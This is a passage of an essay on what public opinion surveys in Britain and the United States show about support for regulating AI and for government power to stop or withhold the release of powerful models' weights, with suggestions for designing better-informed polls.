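The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In the United States, 86% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Taken literally, both views would rule out publishing the weights of such systems, because nobody can switch off copies that others have downloaded. Most respondents probably didn't mean this, and some might have answered differently if they had known what it implied for open models.

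### Hearing the arguments first

Deliberative surveys try to correct for this by informing people before they answer. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey. In July and August 2025, 1,202 Americans read a briefing and arguments for and against several proposals before giving their views. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic AI regulation.

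This is better evidence of considered support for regulation than an ordinary poll, because the respondents had seen the main objection. But they read alone, without debate, and the survey covered regulation in general, not who should control weights.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss AI chatbots and question experts. A similar forum on open weights would be feasible, even across borders. Convening one for every release would take too long, but a single forum could recommend how much evidence of danger should justify a refusal, and a regulator or panel could then apply that standard to each model.

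### How much weight the polls deserve

Few respondents know what model weights are, so the AI Policy Institute left the term out of its 2023 question. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the disputed model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People's own ratings of their knowledge are a poor guide here, since 68% of adults in a June survey by Gallup (2026) called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

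People will also give opinions on things they know nothing about. George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position. Polls on AI that leave out a "not sure" option probably collect some answers of this kind.

Better-informed people might want more outside control. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, found that people who scored well on its knowledge test called more strongly for regulation, while low scorers were more willing to rely on companies. People who merely claimed expertise tended to answer like the low scorers. An advocacy group may define knowledge in a way that favours its own conclusions, so the finding needs repeating with a neutral test.

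The public's limited knowledge of the technology is a good reason not to hold a vote on whether a particular model's weights are safe to release. It is a much weaker reason to ignore public opinion on who should decide and how cautious they should be, because those questions depend on values as well as facts. Similarly, voters don't set interest rates, but they elect the legislators who set a central bank's goals.

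Pollsters could make their results more useful by telling respondents in a sentence or two that anyone can copy and alter published weights and that nobody can recall them. They could then list all the candidates for authority over releases, add a "not sure" option, and ask separately who has the right to decide and who would decide well.
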